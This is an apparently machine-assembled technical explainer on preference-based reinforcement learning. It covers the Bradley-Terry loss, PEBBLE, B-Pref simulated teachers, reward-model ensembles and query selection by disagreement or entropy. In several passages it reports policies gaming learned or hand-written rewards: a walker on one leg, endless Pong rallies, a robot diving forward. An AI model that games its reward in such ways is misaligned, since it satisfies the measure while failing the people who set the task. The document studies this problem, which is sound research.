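# Choosing queries and exploring with reward-model ensembles in preference-based reinforcement learning

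## How a robot policy is trained from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, here a neural network that picks an action in each state, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of a numerical reward. For a robot, someone usually has to write that reward by hand, as a formula over speeds, joint angles and distances to a target, and the formula is easy to get wrong. For example, in *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

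In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares two short clips of behaviour and says which is better, so nobody has to write the reward formula by hand. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the policy trains on the reward model's output. With 200 human comparisons, Lee and colleagues' method got the same walker to use both legs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had earlier scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

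The teacher can answer only a limited number of queries, so much research concerns how to use those answers well. Many systems train several reward models and use the disagreement between them to choose which clips to show the teacher and to steer the policy towards behaviour whose reward is still uncertain. Both uses are additions to a basic training loop that works without them.

### The loop

The training loop has three parts. Christiano and colleagues ran them at the same time, while later systems mostly run them in turn. First, the policy acts in the environment. Second, the program cuts segments from the resulting experience and shows them to the teacher in pairs, called queries. Each segment is a short sequence of states and actions, one or two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The teacher can prefer either segment, call them equally good, or declare them incomparable, in which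 case the program discards the query. Third, the program fits the reward model to all the answers so far by supervised learning. The policy then trains on the new predicted rewards, its behaviour changes, and the teacher compares new segments.

It matters that the questions are asked throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues asked them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task and the policy exploited what the model missed. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless identical rallies.

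The reward model, written $\hat r$, gives a number to each state and action, but the teacher judges whole segments. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the two. It adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and turns the difference into a preference probability, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

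Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

$$-\,y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \;-\; y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]$$

where $y$ records the answer: $y(1)=1$ and $y(0)=0$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$, the reverse if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, and one half each for a tie.

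Suppose each segment has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of $\sigma^1$ the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 2.0, and gives $\sigma^0$ a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is then $e^{2}/(e^{1}+e^{2})$, or about 0.73. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two totals is also larger in the second case, because it is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the teacher's answer, which is 0.73 when the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ and 0.27 when the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$.

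The formula depends only on the difference between the segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to every step's reward has no effect when the segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the policy. A harder problem is that each answer compares whole segments, which are fifty steps long in many experiments, and doesn't show which steps led to the preference. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count this credit-assignment problem among the method's main obstacles, even when the answers are of expert quality.

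The formula also implies that a teacher almost never errs when one segment is far better than the other. People do make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. In the example above, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to about 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

### How PEBBLE arranges it

The 2017 system used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from recent experience and then discard it. This made the system robust to a changing reward but wasted experience. PEBBLE instead used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains on random samples from it. Each entry in the buffer holds a state, an action, the next state, and a reward.

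Each reward in the buffer came from the reward model in use when it was stored. After a few rounds of questions, the buffer mixes rewards from several outdated models, and the policy trains on contradictory numbers. PEBBLE therefore recomputes every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes, a step called relabelling. On a task in which a four-legged robot (Quadruped) learns to walk, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per variant, relabelling alone improved performance markedly.

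PEBBLE's other addition comes before the first question. An untrained policy twitches at random, and a teacher who compares two clips of random twitching has little to go on. Wang and colleagues still name this as a central problem in 2025, and fill the buffer in advance with movements written by a language model. Lee and colleagues instead gave the policy 10,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, in which it seeks varied states and receives no feedback at all. The reward during this phase is

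$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state $s_t$ among the states already in the buffer. A state far from everything seen before earns a lot, and a familiar one earns little. Maximising this quantity roughly maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. On the Quadruped task, pre-training on top of relabelling gave faster learning and a better final policy. The two techniques also help each other, because once a reward model exists, relabelling turns the exploratory experience into ordinary training data for the policy.

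Questions then come in batches, called feedback sessions, until the feedback budget (the total number of questions the teacher will answer) runs out. On the walking robot, PEBBLE had a budget of 1,400 questions and asked 140 in each session, with a session every 20,000 steps, or about twenty episodes. Christiano and colleagues had asked more questions early in training and fewer later. A later comparison by the Berkeley group behind PEBBLE found no large difference between constant, decreasing and increasing schedules on most tasks.

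With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks that Lee and colleagues tried. The robot-arm tasks used many more queries, up to 50,000. No person answered these queries. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's contractors needed, one person would take about 40 to 70 hours to give 50,000 answers, and Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

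### Simulated teachers

Nearly all the evidence in this field comes from simulated teachers. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function, hides that function from the policy, and has a program answer each query by comparing the true reward of the two segments. The program answers instantly, and the experimenter can measure how much true reward the trained policy earns.

Using a program that always answers correctly in place of a person can overstate how well training works with human answers. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, a simulated four-legged "ant", where people did better than the program. This was apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

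Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around one perfect teacher and five imperfect ones to get closer to human behaviour. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in a single way.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with more true reward | no errors |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, computed on the true reward | rationality constant 1 |
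| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips the answer | 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the query if both segments earn too little | adaptive threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close | adaptive threshold |
| Myopic | Counts the end of a segment more than the beginning | discount 0.9 per step |

Stoc errs mostly when the two segments' true total rewards are close, because the rationality constant multiplies the rewards inside the exponentials. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake errs on one query in ten, no matter how obvious the answer is. Myopic discounts earlier steps so heavily that the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

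The thresholds for Skip and Equal change with the policy. Each is a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of a segment. If the policy earns 500 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 per 50-step segment, so the threshold is 2.5. Equal then calls a tie if the two segments' totals differ by less than 2.5, and Skip drops the query if neither total reaches 2.5.

Wrong answers hurt performance most in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Softening the training labels, a common remedy for noisy data, barely helped. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better policies than Oracle did, so forcing a choice between two near-identical segments seems to be worse than calling them equal, at least on a hard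 task.

All five imperfect teachers are still crude. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that human errors depend on what the clips show, which a fixed flip rate does not capture. People confuse clips that look alike, or miss a small object that determines which clip is better. Human answers may also differ widely from benchmark rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human answers contradict the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases on two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The paper treats this as noise, but random slips alone should not push the error rate past 50%, so it seems more likely that the people were judging by something other than the benchmark's reward.

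The usual measure for locomotion is the normalised return, which is the average true reward that the preference-trained policy earns, divided by what the same kind of algorithm earns when it trains on the true reward directly. A value of 1 means that the two did equally well. Values can exceed 1, and Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results than with the true reward on their robotics tasks at 1,400 simulated answers, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier. For robot-arm tasks, the measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean of these scores over ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarter of the results so that one lucky run has little effect on the average. Both measures take the benchmark's definition of the task as correct, and the one-legged walker fully met that definition.

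### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can assign a preference probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. The two segments may be equally good, in which case the teacher's answer would be random however many times the query was repeated. Or the reward model may not have been trained on any comparisons of similar segments.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard names for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, as with whether a tossed coin lands heads or tails, and no further information reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An English reader might put the odds at fifty-fifty that the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" rather than "tail", but a dictionary settles it. Because a teacher can answer only a limited number of queries,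 it matters which kind of uncertainty a query addresses. A query about something the reward model hasn't learned can improve it, while a query whose answer is random mostly wastes the teacher's time. A single reward model outputs 0.5 in both cases, so its output can't be used to tell them apart.

More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is often used as if it did. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that "reducible" depends on what one is allowed to change, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the warning precise with a small constructed example. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place, the label depends on a hidden bit, and the data from the first place carry no information about that bit. One sample from the second place removes the uncertainty about its label, but no number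 of samples from the first place reduces it. Robot training is loosely similar. If every clip in the buffer shows a robot lying on its back, further comparisons of those clips may provide a lot of information about the better way to lie there and very little about how to run.

### What the loop leaves open

One of the two remaining decisions is which pairs to query. Twenty episodes of 1,000 steps, cut into non-overlapping 50-step segments, give 400 segments and 79,800 possible pairs, and a PEBBLE session on the walking robot queries 140 of them. The simplest rule, uniform sampling, draws pairs at random from the buffer. Active selection scores a batch of candidate pairs, for instance by how much several reward models disagree about them, and queries the highest-scoring ones.

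The other decision is where the policy should go to gather new behaviour. After pre-training, PEBBLE's policy is trained to maximise the predicted reward, apart from some randomness built into SAC, so the buffer fills with behaviour that the current reward model already scores highly. An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching uncertain or new states, changes what enters the buffer and therefore which clips the teacher can be shown.

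## What a reward-model ensemble is and what its disagreement measures

A few hundred answers don't determine a single reward function, because many settings of a network's weights fit the answers about equally well but give different rewards to behaviour the answers don't cover. The program therefore trains an ensemble of reward models for the same task, usually three, and compares their predictions. If all three give a preference probability of 0.5, the two segments are probably about equally good. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the answers so far are compatible with either segment being better, so one more answer may help. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed choosing questions by this kind of disagreement in 1992, under the name "query by committee".

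An ensemble also lets the policy train on the average of its members' rewards, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors. Lee and colleagues used three reward models in PEBBLE to make reward learning more stable. The networks are small (three layers of 256 units in PEBBLE, two layers of 64 in the 2017 robotics experiments), so training three of them takes little compute.

Reward networks that start from the same weights and train on the same answers in the same order end up identical, so their disagreement is zero everywhere, even on behaviour that no answer has covered. An ensemble therefore needs some source of variation, and the choice of source affects what its disagreement measures.

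### Making the members differ

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three reward models on a different sample of the teacher's answers. If the teacher had given 700 answers, each model trained on 700 drawn from that set at random with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping. Some answers appear two or three times in a model's sample, and about 1/e of them, or 37%, don't appear at all. Christiano and colleagues held out the same fraction as a validation set for each model and used it to adjust a penalty on large weights, keeping the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They then normalised each model's rewards separately and averaged the results.

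Any given answer appears in all three samples about 25% of the time, in none of them about 5% of the time, and in one or two of them the remaining 70%. If the reward for some behaviour depends on one or two answers, the models trained without those answers will probably predict something else, and the disagreement will be high. If fifty consistent answers cover the behaviour, leaving out a third of them changes little. Bootstrapping therefore measures how much a prediction depends on particular answers. It cannot add variation where there are no answers to resample. If none of the 700 comparisons includes a running robot, the rewards for running come from the networks' initial weights and the way they extrapolate.

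RUNE, introduced in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), trains three reward models on the same answers, but each model starts from its own random weights and processes the answers in its own random batches. Two such networks can fit every answer and still differ on unfamiliar behaviour, because training never corrected what the initial weights produced there. However, they may not differ enough, since networks of the same size, trained by the same algorithm on the same data, may well extrapolate in similar ways.

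Training all the models on the same answers also hides the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher wrongly prefers a clip of a falling robot, all three RUNE models fit the wrong answer. With bootstrapping, there is a 70% chance that only some of the models train on that answer, and the mistake can then show up as disagreement.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. They needed enough diversity to pick out useful queries. Random starting weights don't ensure the stronger requirement that ensemble members differ most where they are most likely to be wrong.

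Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer addressed this problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by giving each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum $f_{\theta_k} + p_k$, and training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$. Where there is plenty of data, $f_{\theta_k}$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members' predictions agree there but stay apart where there is no data. Each member also trains on its own perturbed version of the data. In the reinforcement learning experiments, each piece of experience had a 50% chance of entering a given member's training set.

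The experiments used value networks, which predict future reward, though the algorithm is general. Weng (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, initialized the fixed networks to be as different from one another as possible, and reported better sample efficiency than with random ones on classic control and exploration tasks. Weng's ensembles also predicted value, so neither paper tests the idea on rewards learned from comparisons.

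Work on preferences has used milder versions. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) trains a set of small networks on top of one frozen language model and penalises each for moving away from its own initial weights, which preserves some of the initial differences. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests each reward model on the newest answers, which no member has trained on yet, and resets any that predict them poorly. A badly fitted member inflates the disagreement everywhere, so replacing it should make the remaining disagreement more informative. Dropout and subspace inference draw several predictions from a single network, so they don't have to keep several networks different from one another.

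### Three measures of disagreement

Papers use "disagreement" for at least three quantities. Two apply to a pair of segments, and one applies to a single state and action.

Let $P_i$ be the probability that member $i$ of an ensemble of $N$ gives to the teacher preferring $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$, and let $\bar P$ be the average over members. The variance of the preference probabilities is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(P_i - \bar P\right)^2$$

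Lee and colleagues use this quantity in B-Pref. It is zero when all the members give the same probability, and it can't exceed 0.25.

Each member votes for the segment with the higher total predicted reward. If a fraction $p$ of the members vote for $\sigma^1$, the vote variance is $p(1-p)$, which ignores how confident each member is. Shin and colleagues use this measure and attribute it to Christiano and colleagues. The 2017 description by Christiano and colleagues fits either measure, because it refers only to the variance of the members' predictions about which segment the teacher will prefer. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) multiplies the vote variance by four, so that an even split scores 1, and queries pairs that score above a threshold.

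The two measures can order pairs differently, as three made-up cases show:

| Preference probabilities from three members | Variance of probabilities | Vote variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the top row, all three members predict a preference probability near 0.5, which probably means that the segments are about equally good, yet the vote variance is at its three-member maximum of 2/9. In the middle row, the members differ a lot in confidence but all favor the same segment, so the vote variance is zero. These are the only two values possible with three members, so vote variance can't rank the pairs on which the members split. Seven members would give four possible values.

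The variance of probabilities also misses some disagreement, because the Bradley-Terry formula maps all large reward differences to probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose three members predict that the total reward of $\sigma^1$ is higher by 4, 7 and 10. Their preference probabilities are 0.982, 0.999 and 0.99995, so the variance is almost zero. A low variance is reasonable for choosing queries, since all the members are nearly sure of the answer. But the largest predicted difference is still 2.5 times the smallest, and the policy trains on those rewards.

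An exploration bonus needs a number for each step, because the program adds it to the reward for each state and action. Liang and colleagues use the standard deviation of the members' predicted rewards:

$$\hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_i(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)\right)^2}$$

where $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average prediction. If three members give a step the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.24.

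Researchers differ on which kind of uncertainty ensemble disagreement captures. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, treat the variance between members as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *UBP2* (2026), a method that plans with ensembles of reward, dynamics and value models, classes ordinary disagreement as total uncertainty, which includes noise. For the reward ensemble it instead uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Noise that every member predicts therefore cancels out. This measure requires each member to predict a distribution over rewards, but the more common reward models predict a single number. Their disagreement can also include noise, because bootstrapped members trained on few answers fit different random errors by the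 teacher. These errors average out as the number of answers grows.

### Rewards that differ by a constant

The per-step standard deviation has a problem that the two pair measures don't have. Because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two totals, a constant $c$ added to one member's reward at every step cancels when both segments have $H$ steps:

$$\frac{e^{R^1 + Hc}}{e^{R^0 + Hc} + e^{R^1 + Hc}} = \frac{e^{Hc}\, e^{R^1}}{e^{Hc}\left(e^{R^0} + e^{R^1}\right)} = \frac{e^{R^1}}{e^{R^0} + e^{R^1}}$$

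where $R^0$ and $R^1$ are the original totals. The loss on every comparison therefore stays the same too. The gradient with respect to $c$ is zero, and no number of answers pushes the members towards the same constant. If three members agree perfectly except that their rewards are offset by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, both pair measures are zero and the per-step standard deviation is 0.24 everywhere, permanently.

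An offset like this does little harm on its own. It pays the policy the same bonus at every step, and if all episodes have the same length, a constant bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The harm comes when the members also disagree about something real. Suppose that a robot can either stand or run, and that three reward models give the following rewards per step:

| Model | Standing | Running | Chance that 10 steps of running beat 10 of standing | Standing, shifted | Running, shifted |
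|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0 | | 0 | 0.24 |

The two right-hand columns add 0.3 to all of A's rewards and subtract 0.3 from all of C's. The preference probabilities stay the same, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two versions. However, the standard deviation is high for standing and zero for running in the original version, and zero for standing and high for running in the shifted version. A bonus based on it would encourage the robot to stand in the original version and to run in the shifted one. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the uncertainty of the reward at a single state is undefined until someone chooses a reference point.

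Normalising each member separately supplies a reference point. Suppose that 90% of the steps in the buffer show standing and 10% show running, and that the program subtracts each member's average reward over the buffer. Model A's average is 0.23, so its rewards become −0.03 for standing and 0.27 for running. Model C's become 0.03 and −0.27. The standard deviation is then 0.02 for standing and 0.22 for running, and the shifted version gives the same result. The disagreement is now larger for running, the rare behaviour, which an exploration bonus should encourage. However, the reference point depends on the buffer, so standing becomes the uncertain behaviour once most of the buffer shows running.

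Christiano and colleagues normalised each member in this way so that they could average the members and train the policy. Their query selection used predicted preferences, which the offset doesn't affect. Normalising after averaging would not help, because the average no longer contains the individual offsets.

PEBBLE and RUNE instead pass each reward model's output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Liang and colleagues introduced the bound because many reward functions fit the same set of preferences. The bound limits the offset but doesn't remove it. Tanh allows both versions in the table above, since all their rewards lie between −1 and 1. The wider the spread of rewards needed to fit the answers, the less room is left for an offset. RUNE uses 50-step segments, so a gap of only 0.1 per step adds up to 5, which gives a preference probability of 0.993. The model can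 therefore fit easy answers almost perfectly while using a twentieth of the available range. Further training on error-free answers widens the gap, since the loss keeps falling, and this leaves less room for an offset.

The constant-shift argument implies that Liang and colleagues' bonus need not converge to zero as answers accumulate, although they expect it to. They also reduce the bonus's weight on a fixed schedule, so any remaining offset affects the policy less and less. Common ways of initialising a network keep the initial offsets small by starting its outputs near zero, though training on the answers can also change its average output. Randomised prior functions would make the problem worse in a reward ensemble, because each fixed network adds its own average output and training on comparisons doesn't push the trained part to cancel it.

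Measuring uncertainty on differences avoids the problem altogether. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) draws two plausible reward functions $r$ and $r'$, computes how much better each rates one trajectory than the other, and takes the expected gap between those two figures:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,\left(r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\right) - \left(r'(\tau^0) - r'(\tau^1)\right)\right|\,\right]$$

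Its algorithm queries the teacher only if this exceeds a threshold. A constant added to $r$ cancels inside the first bracket when the trajectories have equal length. The acrobatic flight method instead builds the ensemble's standard deviation into the predicted preference probability, so a wider spread makes the prediction less confident. An offset between members then lowers confidence in correct answers, so training should shrink it.

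Even after the rewards are centred, reward models can differ in ways that comparisons leave open. For example, one model might give a walking robot 1 for each time step in which it pushes off and 0 for each time step in which it swings a leg, while another does the reverse. If the two phases last equally long, the models give nearly the same total to any segment that contains many strides. They also have the same average reward, so normalising changes nothing, but the standard deviation between them is 0.5 at every time step. This is another case of the credit-assignment problem, since members can agree about whole segments while disagreeing about every time step within them.

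### Errors that every member shares

However it is measured, disagreement captures only part of the error. Member $i$'s error on a prediction can be written as $m + u_i$, where $m$ is the average error across members and the $u_i$ sum to zero. The variance between members is the average of $u_i^2$, which does not depend on $m$. But the policy trains on the average of the members' predictions, whose error is exactly $m$. So disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes.

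*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a theoretical paper on ensembles of reward models and language-model judges, makes this point and adds that optimisation can exploit the error that members share. Searching for high-scoring outputs, as policy training does, favours outputs whose shared error is large and positive. For example, if every clip of forward motion so far shows an upright robot, all three reward models may learn that moving forward is good and give a high reward to a robot that dives forward onto its face. The policy then learns to dive, and because the models agree, a query rule based on disagreement would not prioritise showing the dive to the teacher.

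Disagreement can still be a useful guide if the two parts tend to be large in the same places. This seems plausible because a lack of relevant answers should increase both, but it has to be tested.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving ran the most direct test, on language models rather than robots. Their reward models learned to judge summaries of Reddit posts from a public dataset of human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pre-trained language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer and trained the whole network on the comparisons. They bootstrapped the data by giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability.

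In their active-learning experiment, Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a dataset of about 93,000, chose the one that looked most informative, and only then revealed the human answer, until they had 4,096 answers. They tried three ways of choosing. One picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. Another picked the one with the highest variance of preference probabilities across ensemble members. The last, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five random seeds, none gave significantly better accuracy than choosing at random. The result was the same with 1,024 answers, and on a separate test set of news article summaries.

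This result alone doesn't show that the disagreement was uninformative. The selection rule could have been flawed, or all the comparisons could have been about equally useful, in which case no rule can beat random choice by much. Human answers on this task are also very noisy. Even after training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labellers only 62% of the time.

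Gleave and Irving therefore built a version with a known right answer. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and used it as the teacher, drawing each answer at random from its predicted probabilities. They knew the teacher's exact probability for every comparison, so they could measure the error in an ensemble's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then computed the rank correlation between this error and the variance between members. The correlation would be 1 if error and variance ranked the comparisons in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

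The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models gave somewhat higher correlations. Bootstrapping raised them slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so different starting weights may account for nearly all of the correlation.

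Disagreement could not correlate perfectly with error, because it estimates how large an error is likely to be, and the actual error on a particular comparison can be small by luck. A small ensemble also gives a very noisy estimate. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance computed from 3 members has a standard error as large as the variance itself, while with 42 members the standard error is about 22% of the variance. But increasing the ensemble from 3 to 42 members raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.36, so the number of members can't be the main problem.

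Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from a single pre-trained model. Training must stay close to that model to benefit from what it has already learned, which leaves little room for the members to differ. Gleave and Irving also extrapolate that ensembles of thousands of members might give adequate estimates, far more than the three that robotics experiments use.

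If the explanation is correct, it limits how far the result applies to robots, because the reward models in PEBBLE and RUNE start from random weights and have no common starting point to stay close to. Other features of the experiment do apply to robotics, where ensembles are as small as the smallest one Gleave and Irving tested and RUNE's members train on identical answers. When Liang and colleagues compared ensembles of 3, 5 and 7 on a door-opening task, performance hardly changed. Three members may be enough, or the method may not depend much on an accurate measure of uncertainty.

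More recent work on control tasks mostly tests calibration: whether events to which a model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward, sorting the predicted preference probabilities into ten bins and checking each bin against the answers. Its own method, PreferenceEKF, and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error. But calibration concerns the overall preference probability, which combines noise in the answers with the model's lack of knowledge. Gleave and Irving's ensembles were also well calibrated, yet disagreement among their members was a poor guide to where they were wrong. Gleave and Irving's rank-correlation test would be easy to run on robot tasks, because the preference probabilities of a simulated teacher such as B-Pref's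 Stoc are known for every pair.

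## Choosing pairs by disagreement, entropy and coverage

Disagreement selection shows the teacher the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. Suppose a feedback session needs 140 queries, as in PEBBLE's walking experiments. The program first draws a much larger random pool of candidate pairs. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they showed to the teacher, which here would be 1,400. Each of the three reward models gives every pair a preference probability, and the program shows the teacher the 140 pairs whose three probabilities have the highest variance. The reward models train on the answers, and the next session starts with a fresh pool.

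Scoring the pool takes little compute. With 50-step segments, 1,400 pairs and three reward models, it requires 420,000 evaluations of a small network, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. Training three models instead of one adds more compute than scoring does, but systems that average the members' rewards already train all three.

Chance still plays a large part, because the rule can only choose among the pairs randomly drawn into the pool. A pool of 1,400 includes fewer than 2% of the 79,800 possible pairs from twenty episodes. The random draw can also favour some parts of an episode. For example, the *preference comparisons* module in imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards and policies, starts each segment at a random point. In a 1,000-step episode, a step in the middle falls inside 50 of the 951 possible 50-step segments, but the opening step falls inside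 only one. If a robot has to get up off the floor at the start of each episode, the teacher will see less of that than of what it does mid-episode.

Disagreement selection also doesn't account for how useful an answer would be for training the policy. The reward models may disagree strongly about which of two ways for a robot to fall over is better, even though a trained policy would do neither. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation for this kind of reason, and would have preferred to estimate how valuable the information in each answer would be.

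### Entropy selection

Entropy selection needs only one reward model, and Lee and colleagues made it the default in PEBBLE. It scores a pair by the entropy of the predicted preference probability $P$:

$$H(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the answer and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at $P = 0.5$, so the program queries the pairs whose predictions are closest to 0.5. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Active Learning* also present margin sampling and least-confidence sampling. With only two possible answers, all three methods rank pairs by how close $P$ is to 0.5, so they choose the same pairs. Scoring a pool with one model takes a third as many network evaluations as scoring it by the disagreement of three.

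Four made-up pairs show how the scores differ. The last column gives the variance, across ensemble members, of the predicted difference in total reward between the two segments. This is the default score in the imitation library.

| Pair | Preference probabilities | Variance of probabilities | Vote variance | Entropy of the mean | Variance of reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.692 | 0 |
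| B | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.222 | 0.691 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.222 | 0.693 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.99, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.583 | 3.9 |

The variance of probabilities is much higher for pair B than for pair A. In pair B, one member predicts a 90% chance that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ and another predicts 10%, so whichever segment the teacher prefers, one of them will have a loss of 2.3 and its rewards will have to change a lot. In pair A, all three members predict a near tie, so either answer gives each of them a loss of only about 0.7.

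The entropy of the mean barely separates A, B and C, and it ranks B below the other two, because it mixes noise in the answer with ignorance about it. Information gain distinguishes noise from ignorance by subtracting the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. Using a single model, as Lee and colleagues define the rule, doesn't help, because A ranks first and B no higher than third whichever of the three members supplies the probability.

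In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues counted how many ties each selection rule drew from the Equal teacher, which calls a tie when two segments earn similar true rewards. On Quadruped with 2,000 queries, entropy and disagreement selection drew more ties than the other rules. The policies trained with those two rules still earned more reward, so the ties can't have been completely useless. One reason may be that a tie still trains the reward model, by pulling its predicted totals for the two segments together.

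Simulated teachers also make near ties look more useful than they would be with people. The Oracle teacher answers pair A correctly however small the true gap is, so the reward model learns from a correct label. A person who saw no difference between the clips would guess, and the model would train on that guess.

The choice between entropy and disagreement may also depend on the task. Entropy selection did well for PEBBLE on Quadruped, but with *UBP2* it scored lowest of the selection rules tested on a door-opening task, with an average success rate of 0.1%. This is weak evidence against entropy in general, because it comes from one task and *UBP2* learns quite differently from PEBBLE, planning ahead with a learned model of the environment.

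Counting votes avoids A but discards confidence, so C scores the same as B, and D the same as A. Vote entropy, the measure in the Stanford slides, gives different scores from vote variance but the same ranking.

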